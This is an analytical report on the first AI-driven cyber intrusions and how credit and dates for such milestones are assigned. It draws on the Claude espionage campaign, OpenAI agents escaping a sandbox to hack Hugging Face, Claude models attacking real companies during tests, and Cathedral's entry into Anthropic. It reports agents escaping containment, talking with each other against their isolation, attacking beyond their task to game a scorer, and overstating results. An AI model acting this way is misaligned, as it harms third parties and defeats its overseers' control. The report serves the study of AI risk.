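Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

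The attackers chose the targets, built software to coordinate many copies of Claude, and misled the model about the work's purpose. Claude then scouted the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. The attackers gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude exploited a flaw or used stolen passwords. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

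Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of its requests. Tactical work excludes choosing the targets and probably also building the software. The figure also measures work rather than control, so a person's five-minute decision about whether to go ahead would add little to the human share, despite its importance.

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they also did part of the job by hand or with another company's model, Claude's true share was lower. Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

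Outsiders can check little because Anthropic doesn't name any victims, publish logs, or list technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. It also doesn't explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. But admitting that spies had misused its model was embarrassing, which makes the campaign itself easier to believe than the percentage.

Anthropic called the espionage campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", though people approved the main stages. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found an attacker using Claude in a similar way, but people directed that operation much more closely. The espionage campaign is the better candidate for the milestone because Claude seems to have chosen most of the steps, although people could stop it.

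### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents turn known bugs into exploits. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to its technical report, agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

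OpenAI hadn't told the agents to do any of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

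Many of the agents had tasks that happened to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

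Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. This makes it a clearer case of an attack nobody ordered than one in which an agent mistakes a real company for part of an exercise.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, though it had received warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity from an earlier run, and staff decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made some repairs, and resumed the tests two days later.

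Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It had concluded that an AI agent system was responsible but didn't know which model the system used, according to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline (Willison, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on July 21 that the agents were its own.

The investigation by METR and Redwood is good evidence of what the agents did and why, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It is much weaker evidence of the damage, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise (Greenblatt, 2026). The figures for servers and stolen code therefore come from OpenAI.

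Some commenters on the forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wasn't independent at all. OpenAI had set the dates and questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack and relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts.

These limits are serious, but the investigation still had some independence. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to models. OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked for more data, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company shaped them in its favor.

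### Earlier intrusions found later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the review found Claude models had broken into three real organizations during tests. The earliest incidents were in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

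The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.

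It is less clear that nobody ordered these intrusions, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something, and for much of the time they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded that the system was real and kept going. In a different incident, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic's models were first by event date. But the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the evidence for the April date comes from Anthropic's records. Under the publication rule, the priority date for an intrusion nobody ordered is July 21, though an earlier one probably happened in April. An affected organization could confirm the April date by finding the intrusion in its own logs.

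### Cathedral and the limits of permission

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup that former US government staff had founded a few months earlier, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models.

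Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but denied that Cathedral had reached source code, models or customers' conversations. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

This is a hard case because Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that invites outsiders to test the company's security. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data.

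Permission can therefore cover the start of a test without covering everything that follows. Anthropic couldn't give permission for systems it didn't own. If the flawed software ran on the vendors' computers, Cathedral may have needed the vendors' permission too, but neither side has named them. The intrusion is best described as a permitted test whose limits are in dispute.

How much of the work the AI did is also uncertain. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers got in, but not that the agents did it without help. The 12 hours may leave out earlier attempts, since Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days attacking its own software before trying the business tools.

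Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic would prefer its security to look good. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was significant. He said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, 凤凰网 reports.

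### Who demonstrated it?

The people who demonstrate a result in a laboratory usually also publish it. But the spies who used Claude published nothing, and nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever discovered the intrusion, the model's developer, or an outside investigator could be credited with the date instead.

Credit for the milestone, and its date, should go to whoever first published evidence that an AI system had broken into a live network. For the espionage campaign, that was Anthropic, which discovered the campaign, developed the AI system used in it, and investigated it. Because Anthropic filled all three roles, the credit is easy to assign, but its account is hard to check. The record should also say that the spies did it first, though nobody else would have known without Anthropic's report.

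In the Hugging Face case, different organizations filled the three roles. Hugging Face published first and had identified the attacker as an AI agent system, so the intrusion milestone dates from July 16. Only OpenAI could show that nobody had ordered the intrusion, so that finding dates from July 21. The METR and Redwood report came later, on August 26, so it counts as confirmation.

| Event | When it happened | First published | Evidence from anyone else |
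| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XBOW's website tests | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Companies accepted hundreds of its reports |
| Espionage campaign | Detected in mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | None in Anthropic's report |
| ARTEMIS | By December 2025 | December 2025 | University IT staff helped check and fix the flaws |
| Claude's intrusions during tests | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Limited; two organizations hadn't noticed |
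| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic | By October 2026 | October 26, 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the access |

This report credits OpenAI for disclosing the intrusion that nobody ordered, and its date reflects that disclosure rather than an achievement. It would be perverse to treat its failure to contain its agents as a research success.

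### Live networks and simulated ones

Incalmo took over simulated networks in January 2025, about eight months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. About seven months after that, AISI reported that a model had taken over the simulated company in "The Last Ones" without purpose-built software. So spies were using AI to get into real organizations before any model was known to be able to take over that simulated company on its own.

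Several differences help explain this. The attackers had built their own software around Claude, as Incalmo's designers had, and people checked its work. They also had about 30 targets and got into only a few, whereas a model on AISI's range has to complete every step on one network. Claude's accidental intrusions needed even less skill, because they relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

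Success on a simulated network doesn't guarantee success on a real one either. Incalmo had taken over networks of up to 50 machines, but when Lin and colleagues also tried it, with GPT-5, on the university's network of 8,000, it found nothing. It got stuck in the early scouting because its fixed set of tasks was too rigid. The comparison is a little unfair, because Incalmo's designers built it to steal data rather than to report flaws.

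The number of agents may matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, yet it was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It did only about 5% of the work by Greenblatt's account, and the stronger unreleased model did most of the rest. But the agents could share discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A model that fails a range alone might still contribute to a real intrusion as one of hundreds of agents.

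## What an earlier date shows about a group's influence

People often treat an early date as evidence that a group made a difference. A university that was first to show an AI exploiting a known flaw, for example, may say that it alerted the world to the danger. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The group was first.
2. Without the group, the demonstration would have come later.
3. The delay would have mattered.
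4. People acted because of this demonstration and not because of another.

A date is direct evidence only that the group was first. Even if each of the four claims were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists of science have long asked whether someone else would soon have made a discovery if its discoverer hadn't. The American sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists made independently. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single discoverer. Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, explains that Merton thought others would have made those discoveries if someone hadn't got there first. If Darwin hadn't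 published the theory of natural selection, someone else would have, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly did.

Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers pay attention to the problem. AI hacking seems to have met both conditions from 2023. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, practice targets were free, and universities, companies and governments were all interested.

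But Merton also thought that scientists had barely identified the conditions under which discoveries are inevitable. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many people tried and failed. Suppose an average of three groups, working independently, would reach a milestone within a year. The chance that no group does is e⁻³, or about 5%. If funding cuts reduce the average to one group, the chance rises to 37%.

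This calculation uses the Poisson distribution, as Merton's model did, and may be too simple. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the model on 12,564 influential papers, counting papers as multiples if later authors cited them in place of the same earlier work. A few discoveries had far more discoverers than the model predicts, and three older collections of multiples showed the same pattern. One explanation is that researchers crowd around certain problems, which could leave hardly anyone working on other problems. Li and colleagues still concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

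Their main test relies on the disruption index, a score based on whether later papers cite a work without citing its sources. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that nobody can identify breakthroughs from citation patterns. The three older collections don't use the index, but they contain only multiples, so they can't show how often a discovery has a single discoverer. Merton's theory is a good reason to expect a second group to succeed eventually, but the history of AI hacking is a better basis for estimating how soon.

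### How long the next group took

This table gives the lead time for each milestone, measured between publication dates:

| Milestone | First | Next group | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent exploits a known flaw | MIT, October 2023 | Illinois, April 2024 | 6 months |
| Model helps to find a zero-day | TitanFuzz, December 2022 to March 2023 | LLift, August 2023 | 5 to 8 months |
| AI system finds a bug in SQLite | Atlantis, August 6, 2024 | Big Sleep, November 1, 2024 | 87 days |
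| Agent finds a zero-day by reading code | Vulnhuntr, October 19, 2024 | ZeroPath, October 29, 2024 | 10 days |
| Takeover of a simulated network | Incalmo, January 2025 | AISI, April 2026 | 15 months |
| Dozens of serious bugs | XBOW, June 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 8 months |
| Intrusion into live networks | XBOW, June 2025 | Spies using Claude, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Working exploits for unknown memory-safety bugs | Heelan, January 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 | 3 months |

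Most of the lead times are between about three and eight months, but they depend heavily on definitions. For the SQLite bugs, the reports to SQLite's developers were only about 64 days apart, on August 6 and around October 9. If the milestone is instead for an agent to find a memory-safety bug, and Atlantis doesn't count as an agent, Google was first, probably by no more than seven months. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had used AI to find 15 zero-days in open-source software by June 2025.

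The Berkeley result also shows that XBOW's lead depends on the word "dozens". If 15 bugs were enough, Berkeley's June 3 paper would have preceded XBOW's announcement by three weeks. Google announced on August 4 that Big Sleep had found its first 20. A university, a startup and a large AI developer all reached 15 within about two months, so it is unlikely that any one of them was essential to reaching that number.

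The case that others wouldn't soon have matched a result is strongest for Incalmo. It had the longest lead, and some of the failed attempts, such as those by Meta's models and by Happe and Cito's agent, are public. But its lead may have been shorter than it appears. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than Mythos Preview, could do similar work on some networks without Incalmo's software. If Anthropic published this before April 2026, AISI may not have been first to show a general agent taking over a network. However, Anthropic had helped develop Incalmo, so its result wouldn't count as independent.

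### Copying and giving up

A short lead suggests that others would have reached the milestone soon anyway, but doesn't prove it, because the second group may have got the idea from the first. Google Project Zero said that Team Atlanta's find "inspired" it to test SQLite, so the 87 days between the two announcements don't show how long Google would have taken on its own.

Even without Team Atlanta, Google would probably have found a bug somewhere. Google had published its work on Naptime, Big Sleep's predecessor, two months before Team Atlanta's find, and was preparing to try its agent on real software. It might have chosen another program and succeeded at about the same time, so Team Atlanta probably mainly affected which program Google tested.

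A long lead time can also mislead, because researchers may drop a project when somebody else publishes first. Merton noted that fear of losing priority makes scientists secretive and encourages them to publish too early. Both habits make publication dates a poor guide to when each group could have succeeded. For example, ZeroPath's list of bugs begins in July 2024, so the ten days between its announcement and Protect AI's may be very weak evidence of which tool worked first.

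The best evidence that a second group worked independently is a dated record showing that it had succeeded, or at least started, before the first group published. For example, Anthropic's records show that its models' first accidental intrusions happened before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusions were therefore independent, even though Anthropic found them only after the disclosure.

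### Do new models set the dates?

Because most of these groups used models that their rivals could also use, the first to test a new model may be only a few weeks ahead. For example, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones". Similarly, Heelan published his experiment within about two months of the release of the two models he used.

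Measurements of progress also support this view. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the new trend predicted.

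Meserole, by contrast, told Congress that the latest models were on trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone. His main numerical example was SWE-bench Verified, on which researchers had predicted a score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos later scored 93%. But Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and AISI's estimates are more relevant because SWE-bench Verified measures programming rather than hacking.

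The faster models improve, the shorter the lead a team can gain through good engineering. Suppose a team builds tools that let a model complete tasks four times as long as it otherwise could. That is two doublings, so models without the tools would take 16 months to catch up at the November rate and just over nine months at the February rate.

The release of new models doesn't explain all the dates, however. GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023, but the Illinois group didn't publish its one-day result until April 2024, even though its agent needed only 91 lines of code. The group may have spent part of that time waiting for a better version of GPT-4. Fang and colleagues report that the training data for the version they used ended on November 6, 2023, which still leaves up to about five months between that version's release and publication.

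Incalmo is stronger evidence against the view, because the same models almost always failed without its software. The arrival of new models seems to have determined the dates much more in 2026 than in the previous three years. By then, testers like AISI had their networks ready and could try each model as soon as they got access.

### When a delay would have mattered

An earlier demonstration can get a particular flaw fixed sooner. If Google had looked a few months later, the bug it found in SQLite might have reached users. But the benefit was small, because SQLite's library leaves out the affected feature by default.

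A demonstration can also give people time to prepare, though this helps only if they use it. The Illinois paper came out more than two years before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported since September 2026. If it had been published six months later, people would still have had more than a year and a half of warning. AISI's test of Mythos Preview came only five months before the rise, so the same delay would have left no warning at all. A delay can therefore matter more for a later demonstration than for an earlier one.

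### Signs that people acted

A citation in an official document is weak evidence of influence, since its writers might have said the same thing without the cited work. A decision made explicitly in response to a demonstration is better evidence. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is the clearest case, because Anthropic said it had started its own review in response and stopped all its hacking tests when it found signs of a problem. But OpenAI had this influence by admitting an accident, which has little to do with being first to a research result.

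Fang and colleagues at Illinois told OpenAI about their one-day results before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts. The request suggests that OpenAI took the paper seriously, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed its models or safeguards.

Within days of AISI's report on Mythos Preview, two British ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, signed an open letter urging company boards to make cybersecurity a priority, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Given the timing, AISI's result probably made the letter more urgent, but the government might have sent one anyway, because the letter repeated earlier appeals and Anthropic's own announcement had already attracted attention.

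Official reviews tend to cite several demonstrations together. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a publication for legal and data professionals, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites both the AI Cyber Challenge final and Big Sleep. ComplexDiscovery's summary seems to merge two different contests, however, and so gives one AI agent too much credit. It says that a single agent found 77% of the planted flaws in the final and placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, but 77% was DARPA's original figure for all seven finalists combined, all of them AI systems.

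For the history of AI bug-finding, Meserole cited Team Atlanta's SQLite bug, the Berkeley paper and Big Sleep's first 20 finds. He didn't cite TitanFuzz, Vulnhuntr or XBOW, which have better claims to be first. He was arguing that progress had been steady, so he needed several results spread over time and could have replaced any of them with a similar one.

The use of a set of test tasks is much easier to trace than the use of a first demonstration. The British and American government institutes tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and the American hacking tests used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises developed at Stanford (NIST, 2024). Anthropic says its own hacking evaluations began with Cybench three months later. By the time of Mythos 5, it was also using the Berkeley group's tests and ExploitBench. Those tests determined what Anthropic measured before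 releasing a model, whether or not their designers had been first to demonstrate anything.

### When confirmation matters more

Merton thought that repeated discoveries were useful because they help confirm that a finding is true and make people more likely to notice it. A discovery can be published and have no effect until somebody makes it again. The MIT agent may be an example, since the Illinois group didn't cite it the following year.

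Confirmation is especially valuable when the original claim comes from a company with something to sell. People disagreed about how much Mythos Preview had changed, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments felt they needed independent verification. AISI could provide it because it had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, which let it compare the model with earlier ones.

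An invented example shows how much such a test can add. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model can take over a network. Its developer would announce a success 90% of the time if the model could do it, and 50% of the time if it couldn't. Hearing the announcement should raise your estimate to about 64%. An independent tester then also reports success. If the tester would do so 90% of the time when the model could do it, and only 10% of the time when it couldn't, this second report should raise your estimate from 64% to about 94%.

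The order doesn't affect the final figure. An independent test is valuable because the tester is less likely to report a false success, and it would be just as valuable if it came first. AISI gave some evidence of its reliability by reporting that the same model had failed on AISI's industrial range.

AISI's report seems to have changed how people saw Anthropic's claims. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the report backed up Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. This went a little too far, because AISI had tested the model on practice exercises and simulated networks and hadn't checked the thousands of unknown bugs that Anthropic said it had found in real software. The report was good evidence that the model was very good at hacking, but the software's maintainers still needed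 to confirm Anthropic's bug count.

AISI also needed early access from Anthropic to run the test so quickly. Safety-motivated testers can check a developer's claims only while developers grant them access or the law requires it.

### How much safety-motivated groups added

Critics could argue that safety-motivated work on AI hacking mostly repeated what industry and universities would have shown anyway, and they would have a good case. No safety-motivated group achieved any of the eight firsts in the table of lead times, and AISI's claim to the first network takeover by a general agent is uncertain. Companies, academics and AI developers would have had reasons to test AI hacking even if nobody had worried about catastrophic risks.

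Safety-motivated money supported some of the academic work. Open Philanthropy partly funded the Illinois group, which has a provisional claim to the first agent that wrote exploits from descriptions of known flaws. But Good Ventures dates the grant to only three months before the group's paper on the agent, so there is little reason to think the money was essential to the result.

The funders can make a better case for their influence by citing the tests they paid for, such as Cybench. But this money also came late. Good Ventures made its grant to Stanford only four months before the American institute's test, so much of the work may already have been done.

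Merton's work also suggests that funders were right to support several similar projects. He warned that cutting "wasteful duplication" could reduce the chance that anyone solved a hard problem. Open Philanthropy's five hacking grants overlapped, but nobody could have predicted which set of tests governments and developers would choose.

Without Cybench, the American institute would probably have used another test. InterCode-CTF had been available since 2023, Meta had published its own tests, and the British institute had private ones. But InterCode-CTF had become too easy by the end of 2024, so Cybench, a harder public test, was an improvement even though it wasn't the first.
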